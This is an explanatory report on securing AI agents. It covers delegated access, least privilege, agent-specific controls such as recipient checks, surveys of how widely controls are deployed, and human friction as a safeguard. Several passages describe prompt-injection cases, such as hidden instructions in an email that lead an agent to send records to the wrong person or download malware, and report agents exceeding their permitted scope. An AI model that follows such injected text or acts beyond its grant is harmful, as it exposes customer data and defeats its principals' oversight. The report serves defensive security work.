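# Security controls for AI agents: what they are, how widely they are deployed, and the part human friction played

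## AI agents, delegated access and the controls that apply to them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent takes the action itself. Companies use agents to manage calendars, answer customers, sift security alerts and write software. All of these tasks require access to the company's systems, which a member of staff lends to the agent or the organisation assigns to it. Delegated access is authority that a person or organisation gives an agent to act on their behalf.

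Computer security has long dealt with people and with conventional programs, whose steps a programmer fixed in advance. Agents share some traits with each, so some older protections fit them and others need changes.

### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a customer emails a company and asks for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. European data-protection law gives her a right to it, and companies call this an access request. A clerk in the privacy team passes the message to an agent with a one-line instruction to answer it.

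A model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses the agent's actions. It takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a database on its own. A surrounding program, often called a harness, sends it the clerk's instruction, the customer's email and a list of available tools with a short description of each. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a search of the order system for the customer's address, the harness runs the search. Each request by an agent to another system, such as reading a file, sending an email or deleting a record, is called a tool call. The order system returns three orders, the harness adds them to the model's input, and the model produces its next request.

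*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes the same pattern in general terms. The system takes in instructions, uses them to gather further context, processes what it finds, may act, and returns a response. The paper stresses that the exchange between agent and model repeats, with the agent fetching new data and tools several times. The project excludes systems that only look up documents before answering and language models that work from their training alone.

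For the access request, the loop might run fifteen times. A note on one order mentions a complaint, so the agent also searches the support tickets, although nobody told it to. It puts the results into one document, removes other customers' names, perhaps has a second agent check the draft, and emails it to the customer. The clerk sees a message that the job is done.

Memory carries the agent through all this. Working memory holds the material of the task in hand, and long-term memory keeps notes from one task to the next, for instance that complaints before 2022 sit in an older archive. Center for Internet Security's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* treats both as part of what determines the agent's behaviour, so that an attacker who plants a false note can change what the agent does weeks later. (The Center is a non-profit organisation that publishes a widely used list of security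 measures.)

The clerk gave the agent a goal and left it to choose the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, regard this as the root of the difficulty. An agent may be able to reach the same result in several ways that involve different data and outside services. It could process the customer's records on the company's own machines or disclose them to another party by sending them to a hosted analysis service, and the finished reply might look identical. A correct result therefore does not prove that the agent stayed within the authority the clerk meant to give it.

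A second difficulty is that instructions and data reach an agent's model together as text, whereas conventional software keeps its instructions in code, apart from the data. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads that leads it to do something its user did not ask for. The customer's email might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to attach the records of another account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompts lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

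### Whose access the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it borrow a person's. The clerk types her password into the agent's settings, or runs the agent on her laptop under her own account. The agent can then open whatever she can, and the order system logs each search under her name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments on the concept paper, says this pattern has quickly become common. The long-standing objection is that when two actors share a login, nobody can show afterwards which of them did what, and that proof is a core requirement in banking and health care. NIST raises the same objection to agents that run locally under a user's account, since they impersonate the user and inherit all of the user's access.

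The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, credentials and permissions. It can then receive authority in two ways, which Microsoft calls attended and unattended. In attended access, a person signs in first, and the agent receives a credential that carries both its own identity and that person's permissions. The agent can reach only what the person may reach and has consented to share. Microsoft gives the example of a support agent that reads the tickets its user is allowed to see. In unattended access, nobody is signed in and the agent works under its own authority, as when a background agent summarises system events overnight. Microsoft uses "delegated access" only for the attended kind. The wider sense of the term covers both, because the organisation has passed authority to the overnight agent.

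A separate identity lets the organisation tell an agent's operations from those of its staff, customers and ordinary applications. It also suits agents better than an application account does. Microsoft points out that application accounts are expected to be stable over the long term and to have a known owner, while automated processes may create and destroy agents in large numbers. Records can still identify the user when an agent has its own identity. A draft circulated at the IETF (2026), the body that sets many internet standards, would keep the user's details in each access decision and in the audit trail.

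An identity establishes who is acting. To describe what the actor may do, Zhou and Zhang distinguish several terms that people often use interchangeably. *Authority* is the whole range of resources someone may reach and effects they may bring about. The clerk's authority might cover all customer records and email to any address. A *permission* is one unit of policy, such as being allowed to read the order system. A *grant* passes part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's own rules. For example, a grant might let the agent read one customer's records for a single request and send the result to the address on file. An *approval* is an explicit yes from the user or a designated reviewer, which either lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. The privacy officer who reads the finished document and releases it has given an approval.

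None of this can be inferred from the agent's list of tools. An email tool lets the agent send email, but the grant determines whether it may send a particular document to a particular person. Zhou and Zhang require a separate decision at each boundary the data crosses, so permission to read a record does not include permission to pass it to an outside service, share it with a second agent or deliver it to a customer.

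The standard rule for deciding how much access to grant is least privilege, which gives an actor only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. A competent administrator can work that out in advance for a payroll program. It is harder for an agent, and Booth and colleagues asked the public how anyone can establish least privilege when the agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Zhou and Zhang add that an administrator might limit permissions to exactly what the agent's plan requires and still grant too much, because the plan itself was more intrusive than necessary. For example, a plan to send the records to a hosted service requires permission to disclose them, but a plan that kept the work in-house would not.

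### What security controls do

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs harm to systems and data. Under NIST's definition, controls protect confidentiality (only the right people see the data), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (people can get it when they need it).

The four verbs in the definition describe different functions. A login page that turns away a stranger prevents harm. An alert that fires when one account opens a thousand records detects it. A cap on how many records an account can open in an hour limits it, and a backup repairs some of it. Repair is the least effective of the four for an access request. The company can restore a deleted file, but withdrawing the agent's access does not recover customer data that a stranger has already received. NIST also counts deterrence as a protective measure,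 though it works only on someone who cares about the consequences.

Most sizeable organisations already run a general security programme. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework divides such a programme into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Center for Internet Security lists 18 controls. The following measures, familiar to most office workers, come up repeatedly in discussions of agents.

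| Control | How it works | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in checks | Demand a password and often a second proof, such as a code from a phone | Prevent |
| Role-based permissions | Tie access to a person's job, so that sales staff cannot open payroll | Prevent, limit |
| Network limits | Block traffic between systems that have no reason to communicate | Limit |
| Data-loss filters | Scan outgoing messages and files for card numbers, customer records and the like | Prevent, detect |
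| Logging | Records which account did what, and when | Detect |
| Staff training | Teaches people to recognise fraudulent messages and handle data with care | Prevent |

Organisations that use agents still need this programme. Agents run on ordinary computers and networks, and an attacker can steal an agent's key from an unprotected file in the same way as any other key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list strong authentication and short-lived credentials among the measures an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents.

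### When a control counts as agent-specific

An agent-specific control is one designed or reconfigured for an actor that chooses its own steps, can be misled by what it reads, and acts at machine speed. Employees and conventional scripts have some of these properties, but an agent has all three. Employees choose their own steps, and fraudsters mislead them by email every day, but they can open records only at human speed. A conventional script runs at machine speed, but a programmer fixed its steps, and a sentence in a customer's letter will not normally change them.

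Almost any control can be said to cover agents in some loose sense, so the definition needs a test. A reasonably good one is whether the security team would have had reason to set up the control in exactly this form if the organisation had no agents. If so, the control is a general one that happens to apply to an agent. For example, adding an agent's account to an existing log may be well worth doing, but it does not make the log agent-specific, because the log still works the same way.

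**Multi-factor sign-in** applies unchanged and is not specific to agents. It requires two or more kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, and protects the clerk's account whether or not she uses an agent. It gives little control over the agent because the check happens before the agent chooses what to do. Persona (2026), an identity-verification company that sells a remedy for this problem, argued on its website that an agent can satisfy every classic factor through legitimate delegation and then widen the scope of its work, and that the person who authorised it may be unable to see what happens next. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* replaces the password with a cryptographic key for agents, but the control is still general because ordinary programs have long signed in with keys.

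**Rotating a service account's key** is also a general security control. A service account belongs to a program, and administrators replace its secret key at intervals so that a stolen copy stops working. NIST traces many serious security incidents over the years to static and long-lived credentials, and most of those incidents involved no agent. Rotation should continue when an agent uses the account, but it doesn't stop an agent that has been misled by a document, because that agent is the rightful holder of a valid key. A key that expires when the agent's task ends is closer to an agent-specific control. It reduces the time available for mistakes, but engineers already issued such keys to short-lived cloud programs. The control becomes agent-specific when the key's permissions are also limited to what the particular task requires.

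A **data-loss filter** set up for staff needs reconfiguring to suit an agent. Such a filter might block any email containing more than fifty customer records. A reply to an access request contains one customer's records, so it passes, even if it is going to the wrong person. An agent could send a thousand such replies in an afternoon without triggering the filter. The security team would have to make the filter count records across messages and cover the other ways data can leave, including calls to hosted services and handovers to other agents. The Five Eyes guidance recommends data-loss controls "specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours" but does not explain how to tune them. A filter that checks an agent's email but has not been reconfigured is still a general control, even if its vendor lists it under agent security.

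A **per-tool allow-list** names the tools an agent may call, and the harness refuses the rest. Administrators have long kept lists of approved programs, but a list of tools for one agent is a new control, because a conventional script calls only what its programmer wrote into it and gains little from such a list. The Center for Internet Security puts strict tool allow-listing first among its requirements for agents. The Five Eyes agencies would also restrict each tool to its approved version. Otherwise, a tool could begin forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stayed the same, and the list would still allow it.

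The agent in the access request must be able to send email, so its list includes the email tool, but the list does not restrict whom it writes to. A **check on each tool call's recipient** fills that gap and is the clearest case of a new, agent-specific control. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues the agent a credential that says only that it may send mail. A retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, and the mail service verifies the credential and delivers to Bob. Every component has worked correctly, but the recipient restriction was lost when the system turned the policy into a credential. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that the implementation allow only what the approved policy allows. Either the mail service or a checkpoint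 in front of it therefore has to compare the address with the grant each time.

If the model makes that comparison, the document that asked it to email Bob can influence the result. Sander (2026), in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, requires fixed rules outside the model to clear every action on a protected resource, and states the principle as "Model output is never an authorization signal." A company-wide ban on email to outside addresses also checks recipients, but it is not specific to agents, and it would block the reply to the customer as well as the message to Bob.

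Some practitioners doubt that agents need a separate class of controls. TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* argues that least privilege, strong authentication and separation of duties remain the fundamentals, and that only their application changes. Sander, whose company Astrix was the principal author of the Center for Internet Security's guide to agents, sees it as a strength that the guide stays within the 18 existing controls. NIST likewise has a project to tailor its standard catalogue of controls to single agents and groups of agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (renamed in October 2026 after an executive order replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage), so far offers a draft outline for predictive systems but none for agents.

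The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. The TechRadar article also holds that many assumptions behind today's controls are no longer sufficient, and the guide that stays within the 18 controls still calls for tool allow-lists and fixed authorisation rules. Whether a recipient check is a new control or a new application of an old principle is mostly a question of classification. Somebody has to build it either way, and an organisation that has only enrolled its agents in the existing programme has not done so. The definition therefore uses the word "reconfigured", so that an old control counts only if it has been adapted.

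Two questions remain. The first is how many organisations have controls that would pass this test. Surveys in 2026 found many organisations running agents but few with broad controls built for them. The second is why the general controls, which worked tolerably well while people did the work, might not be enough once agents do it. Part of the reason may be that those controls relied on people to hesitate.

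## How many organisations have deployed agent-specific controls

At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, Erik Bradley, chief strategist at the market-research firm Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), said that 37% of organisations had AI agents deployed or in active testing, up ten percentage points in a year. He added that 20% had no agent-specific security controls and only 3% had broad ones. SiliconANGLE reported these figures in *Security buyers push back on tool sprawl* (2026).

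The 37% given on stage covers only organisations that had deployed or tested agents "for cybersecurity tasks", according to ETR's (2026) announcement of the study. It would include a company whose security team used an agent to sift alerts, but not one that used agents only to answer customers. Surveys with a wider definition give higher figures. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, 40% of organisations had agents in production and another 31% were running pilots or tests. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* gives a figure of 64% in pilot or production, from a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals in a report by the security company Check Point.

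ETR surveyed 517 security-focused technology leaders from its own panel, four fifths of them directors or above. If 20% had no agent-specific controls and 3% had deployed them broadly across production, the other 77% were in between. ETR's announcement does not break down that group or give the question's wording or the possible answers. Many of the 77% probably had controls on some agents, or on pilots but not on agents in daily use. Others may have had only plans, or may not have known. Broad deployment was rare among these respondents, but the figures do not show that most of them had nothing in place.

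It is also unclear from the announcement which respondents the control figures cover. The 3% is about 16 organisations if all 517 answered, or about six if ETR asked only those with agents. Dividing 3 by 37 to conclude that 8% of organisations with agents have broad controls would be a mistake in both cases. If only organisations with agents answered, the share is already 3%. If everyone answered, the 3% may include organisations that use agents only outside the security team, which are not counted in the 37%.

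Other surveys with similarly general questions produced very different totals. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders and found that 57% had no formal governance controls for agents, almost three times ETR's 20%. Both figures could be right, because an organisation whose engineers had set up a tool allow-list without formal governance would count as having a control under ETR's wording but not under Arkose's.

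The earliest of these surveys, NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (November 2025), reported that 29% of more than 160 security leaders had comprehensive controls. Four months later, ETR's survey found broad controls at 3%. The difference is almost certainly due to wording, since a security chief can consider controls comprehensive before they cover every agent in production. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* (2025) adds that fewer than 10% of NeuralTrust's respondents reached "Proactive", a high tier on the security company's own governance scale. NeuralTrust's figures for agent deployment also vary with the question. It reported that 72% of organisations were implementing or scaling agents, but when it asked which AI technologies they had deployed so far, 19% named agents for internal workflows and 4% named customer-facing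 agents.

### Surveys of particular controls

Survey questions about a single control leave respondents less room for interpretation. The most detailed set comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm that surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, a vendor of protection for AI agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the others relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

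Explicit limits on an agent's actions rank low in other surveys too. Illumio, which sells network-segmentation software, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets and published the results in October 2026. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a quarter of them chose defined permissions as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other option. This figure reflects priorities rather than deployment, because an organisation can keep an allow-list and still consider two other controls more important. *The governance gap*, a survey of technical decision-makers by the technology investor Georgian, comes closer to measuring deployment. Its least adopted guardrail, at 29%, was policy-as-code, which means access rules that software reads and enforces automatically. Bradley said that the control most capable of preventing unauthorised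 actions was the least widely implemented. ETR's announcement does not name that control, but these two results would fit his description.

A minority of organisations decide whether to allow an action at the moment an agent attempts it. In EMA's survey, 34.2% did so. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 38% required a person's approval when an agent exceeded its scope, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, draws on a survey of 1,253 security professionals. Of these, 91% learned what an agent had done only afterwards, and 23% enforced rules while an action was under way. The report also found that 73% of organisations used AI tools and 7% governed them in real time. That 7% covers AI tools in general, including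 chatbots, so it does not measure how many organisations have agent-specific controls.

Survey results on monitoring depend on how specific the question is. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. In EMA's survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. When an agent acted outside its scope, 32.2% of EMA's respondents had automatic systems that could spot and stop it within minutes, while for 54.5% this took hours and work by hand.

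Some measures are fairly common. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% had the rule but did not enforce it consistently. Two thirds of the Cloud Security Alliance's 418 respondents said they had clear guardrails that define an agent's boundaries. In Georgian's survey, the most common guardrail, at 75%, was an approval gate, where the agent cannot continue until a person agrees.

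| Survey and sponsor | Respondents and date | Controls and shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETR, own study | 517 security leaders; March 2026 | Broad agent-specific controls 3%; none 20% | ETR |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders; September 2026 | Least privilege 32.7%; authorisation at the moment of action 34.2%; containment within minutes 32.2% | Mascellino |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers; October 2026 | Able to audit every action 49%; defined permissions among two main controls 25% | Zorz |
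| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals; January 2026 | Automatic blocking of out-of-scope actions 11%; formal process for retiring agents 21% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Cybersecurity Insiders, with Netskope | 1,253 security professionals; 2026 | Rules enforced during the action 23%; real-time governance of AI tools 7% | Cybersecurity Insiders |
| Georgian | Technical decision-makers; undated | Approval gates 75%; policy-as-code 29% | Georgian |
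| Arkose Labs | 300 enterprise leaders; undated | No formal governance controls for agents 57% | Arkose Labs |
| NeuralTrust | More than 160 security leaders; November 2025 | "Comprehensive" controls 29% | *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* |

### How reliable the figures are

Most of the sponsors sell products meant to fix the shortage of controls they report. Cequence sells control over agent traffic, and its survey found that this traffic is poorly controlled. Token Security, which sells identity management for agents, financed the Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. These interests don't make the answers false, but they do affect which questions respondents are asked and which results reach the headline. For example, Cequence claimed in its headline that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents are not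 over-provisioned, but that figure counts everyone who was "at least somewhat confident".

The agent-security company Zenity financed and helped to write a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). In it, 53% of 445 respondents said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said that agents never did. Zenity's chief executive then described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations. He could reach that figure only by counting everyone who had not answered "never", including people who may not have known.

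None of these samples was random. ETR used its own panel, the Alliance collected answers online, and EMA admitted only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Even a random sample of EMA's size would be imprecise. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.327 and *n* = 202, that is about 6.5 percentage points, so the true share using least privilege could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 39%. EMA's three figures of 32.7%, 34.2% and 32.2% represent 66, 69 and 65 people, which are too close to rank. The formula accounts only for random sampling error and cannot correct for a panel whose members differ from other organisations.

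The definitions in these surveys are as much of a problem as the sampling. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes with no human approval. These systems included robotic process automation, which usually runs fixed scripts and so does not count as an agent.

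Figures for incidents vary for the same reason. The Alliance's survey for Zenity, in September and November 2025, found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Its survey for Token Security, in January 2026, found 65%. The two periods overlap by most of a year, so a real increase is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap, and sampling error would account for only about six or seven points. Different wording or different respondents must explain most of the gap. EMA also found 65%, but for agents acting outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Illumio's 76% covers any AI-related "issue or warning sign". *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) breaks that figure down. The most common item, at 35%, was an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed,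 so the 76% would include cases where an employee ignored the recommendation.

Also oddly, no respondent to the survey for Token Security reported an absence of material business impact. By contrast, DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official UK survey, found that only 19% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack suffered any negative outcome, and the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the UK survey counts phishing emails as attacks. Even so, respondents to the Token Security survey probably recalled only harmful incidents or had no easy way to report a harmless one.

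Finally, the surveys rely on self-reports, and respondents can report only what they know. In the Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, while 82% had discovered agents they did not know about. The Alliance sees a contradiction, but the figures don't necessarily conflict, because an organisation with good discovery tools will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. Illumio's drop from 84% to 49% is better evidence of overconfidence, because the same people gave both answers, and the lower figure came from a more exact question.

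### Official statistics and academic research

Official statisticians use representative samples and have no product to sell, and their surveys find far less AI in use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at between 17% and 20% of US businesses from December 2025 to May 2026. The UK survey, which the research company Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025, covered 2,112 businesses. It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and that 24% of this group had cyber security practices or processes for managing its risks. Because the survey specifies which respondents the 24% covers, the two percentages can be multiplied, which gives about 7% of all UK businesses. Netskope's figure is also 7%, but only by coincidence, as it describes a different population and different practices.

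Both government surveys cover AI of every kind, so neither gives a rate for agent-specific controls. They do show how poorly the vendors' samples represent organisations in general. Most businesses are very small, and in the UK survey only 43% of the smallest businesses required two-factor sign-in, against 90% of large ones. The vendors' figures may be roughly right for large companies with security departments, but they can't be generalised to all organisations.

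Many organisations also lack ordinary security controls that are much older than agents. Among businesses of all sizes in the UK survey, 73% restricted administrator rights, 47% required two-factor sign-in and 30% monitored what users did. Some of the shortfall in agent-specific controls is therefore part of a wider shortfall in security.

The closest academic counterpart is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main analysis covers the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the practitioners who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the general order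 of the work in advance. One team let its agent read the company's systems and write bug reports but not change anything. Others tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy before releasing them, or gave the agent only the permissions of the employee using it.

Several of these measures, such as a limit of ten steps, would count as agent-specific controls because no one would apply them to a human employee. But the teams installed them mainly to make the agents reliable. Interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security, and said that security came about implicitly through the design. Surveys of security staff, such as ETR's, could therefore undercount these controls, because a security chief might not know they exist or might not think of them as security controls.

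Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and their own professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat their results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The results are also a year old. In Illumio's survey, 70% of organisations said they now let AI make decisions that would have required human approval a year earlier, so some of the tight limits of 2025 have probably loosened.

### Why controls lag behind deployment

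Of the several explanations that the surveys and commentators offer, unclear ownership has the most data behind it. In the Alliance's survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents said more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Arkose Labs found responsibility for agent risk spread across AI, security, fraud and identity teams, and in Vanson Bourne's survey 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, told Zorz that the business leader who approves an agent should answer for its results, and that the chief information security officer should own the limits on it. If nobody has settled this, the department that knows what the agent needs may assume the security team will restrict it, and the security team may not know enough about the work to do so.

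Organisations also have no agreed model to copy. ETR asked its respondents which governance model would be right for agents, and Bradley said that every answer drew 23% or 24%. This is good evidence that security leaders disagree, but it doesn't show which model is best, and Bradley called the data useless. An official template might help, but NIST is still preparing one.

A security team cannot restrict an agent it does not know about, and in EMA's survey 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents. The unknown agents that the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents discovered came most often from internal automation and scripting (51%), AI platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), and automation built into software the organisation already rented (40%). Employees can start agents in any of these places without making a purchase that would alert the security team. About 30% of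 pilots in EMA's survey had also stopped, and many of them left behind credentials and access to production systems. Logs are of limited help in finding unknown agents. In the Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

Nandakumara offers a fourth reason, the fear that too tight a limit will stop the work that made an agent worth having. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in his experience "that day rarely comes". He works for a company that sells restrictions, and no survey has tested his claim directly, though some results are consistent with it. In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. In Vanson Bourne's, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects,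 and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control.

When Pan and colleagues asked people who build agents to rank their development priorities, 38% put core technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. Teams still struggling to make an agent give correct answers have little time to add controls such as a recipient check.

The published results do not prove what causes the delay, because they only report missing owners and missing controls side by side. Researchers would need to compare organisations whose agents have named owners with similar organisations whose agents do not, and see which group adopts more controls. Much of the lag may also have a simpler cause, which is that security measures spread more slowly than AI use. The UK figure for two-factor sign-in is only 47%, though nobody disputes the measure, while most of Illumio's respondents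 had handed new decisions to AI within a single year.

### What the surveys establish

The evidence does not support a precise rate of deployment or the claim that most organisations running agents have no controls on them. By ETR's figures, up to 77% could have some controls in place, and more than half of EMA's respondents enforce a separate identity for each agent.

The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion, that most organisations using agents lack software that automatically enforces limits on what each agent may do. Across four surveys with different respondents and wording, 11% reported automatic blocking, 23% enforcement during the action, 29% policy-as-code, 33% least privilege and 34% authorisation at the moment of action. Respondents' overconfidence would make the true figures lower, while the sponsors' interest in alarming results would make them higher. Because most of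 the sponsors share that interest, the agreement between their surveys is weaker evidence than it looks. The two studies not tied to a security product deserve more weight. ETR found broad controls at 3%, and Pan and colleagues concluded that systematic security mechanisms for agents remained an open challenge.

Where automatic enforcement is missing, organisations mostly rely on people. Approval gates are the most common guardrail in Georgian's survey, and in the Alliance's survey the most common response to an out-of-scope action is to require a person's approval. Yet 70% of Illumio's respondents had let AI make decisions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

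## Human friction as an unplanned safeguard

Companies deliberately build approval gates into their procedures, but people also slow down and stop where no procedure tells them to. A clerk who has to open forty customer files may give up at the tenth, or begin to wonder why anyone wants them. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), an article on CIO.com, argues that companies' security controls depended on this behaviour, and calls human slowness "an accidental safety property embedded in every process we built".

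The article grew partly out of a test in which an IT-support agent pieced together a confidential reorganisation from material it was allowed to read. Its examples of friction are an analyst who hesitates before running a dozen sensitive queries in a row and an employee who feels, seven steps into a task, that something is wrong. Agents take the same steps without that unease, and older controls don't compensate for its absence. The article cites ETR's survey, which suggests that agents are spreading faster than controls. The survey can't show that hesitation ever prevented harm, so the claim that friction worked as a safeguard rests on reasoning and particular cases.

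### Delay, effort, doubt and fear

Human friction is the delay, effort, doubt and fear of consequences that slow or stop a person part-way through a task. Each works differently, and agents remove some more than others.

Delay can prevent harm even when nobody suspects anything. While a fraudulent email sits unread during a clerk's lunch break, a colleague or a filter may catch it. Some actions also take too much effort to be worthwhile, such as reading ten thousand expense claims to work out who has been meeting whom. Delay and effort don't depend on judgement, so they hinder honest work as much as harmful work. Doubt is more selective, because a person who notices that a supplier's bank details changed the day before a large payment has a reason to stop that payment but not others.

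Fear of consequences depends on the chance of being caught. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) gives the standard economic account, in which the expected cost of breaking a rule is the probability of detection times the probability of punishment times the penalty. An employee who estimates these at 10%, 50% and $100,000 faces an expected cost of $5,000 and may decide not to look at a celebrity's medical file. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Andre Durand, chief executive of the identity company Ping Identity, said in SiliconANGLE's *Three insights you may have missed from theCUBE’s coverage of RSAC 2026* (2026) that for agents "there's no equivalent of a consequence" and that guardrails should therefore be tighter. His company sells such guardrails, but the observation is hard to dispute. The person who delegated the task can still lose her job, but that fear covers only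 the outcomes she foresees, and she may not be watching when the agent acts.

A deliberate pause is a stop that an organisation builds into a process, such as a second signature or a waiting period. Under separation of duties, for example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it, so a thief needs an accomplice. *Desirable Inefficiency*, a 2018 law article by Ohm and Frankle, gives several examples from computing. One is an iPhone that imposed no wait after the first four wrong passcodes, one minute after the fifth, and longer waits after that, up to an hour after the ninth. The waits for nine wrong guesses total 96 minutes, which is a nuisance to a forgetful owner but a serious obstacle to a thief with thousands of codes to try.

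The phone makes a robot wait as long as a person. A deliberate pause enforced by software therefore remains when a task is automated, and removing it requires changing a setting or a written procedure. Human friction is not written into any procedure, so a company can lose it without anyone approving the change.

A second signature adds little protection if the person signing never doubts anything. A company can also undo separation of duties by accident if it has one agent prepare payments and another copy of the same model release them. The procedure still has two parties, but a document that misleads one may well mislead the other.

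### An email filter that needed slow readers

Email security has relied partly on human delay. Secure email gateways inspect each message before delivery. Other products connect to the mailbox through the mail provider's programming interface, scan messages after they arrive and remove the dangerous ones. This later check is useful because most people do not open a message as soon as it arrives.

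TechTarget's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports what email security companies told Gabe Knuth, an analyst at the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group, at the RSAC conference in March 2026. They said employees' agents were defeating security products that work after an email is delivered, because an agent can process a new message before the product has acted on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the filter takes one minute to remove a dangerous message and a clerk checks her inbox once an hour. If messages arrive at random times, she will see about one in sixty dangerous messages before the filter removes it. An agent that processes each message within seconds of its arrival will read all sixty. The filter is equally fast and accurate in both cases, but it protects the clerk from about 98% of dangerous messages and the agent from none. Removing a message afterwards is of little use if it contained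 a prompt injection that the agent has already followed.

Proofpoint, an email security vendor, draws the same conclusion and argues that the only place left to intervene is before delivery. That argument favors companies that sell pre-delivery filters, and it isn't quite true. Once a company notices that the delay mattered, it can easily restore it by hiding each new message from the agent for one minute, until the filter has finished with it.

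Knuth names no products and gives no failure rate, and his informants have a stake in the problem. *Agentic Email*, an undated article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, says its author had heard of no major security incident from agents handling email, but warns that this might give a false sense of security. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore much stronger than the evidence of damage.

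### Older versions of the idea

Lawyers noticed the same pattern in privacy long before companies had AI agents. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists sought the FBI's compiled record of one man's arrests and convictions. Many entries in such a record are already public, but they are scattered among courthouses and police stations around the country. The US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the compilation because collecting the entries in one place threatened a person's privacy in a way the scattered records did not. It called the protection the scattering had provided "practical obscurity".

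Surden turned this into a general account, which treats laws, markets, social norms and physical or technical barriers as different ways of making an action harder or less worthwhile. Some barriers are explicit, such as a fence built to keep people out. Others, which he calls latent structural constraints, are by-products of the current state of technology. His example is the social security numbers and financial details in paper court files. To find them, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large files and search thousands of pages by hand. No law forbade this, but hardly anyone did it on a large scale. That protection disappeared once courts put searchable documents on public websites.

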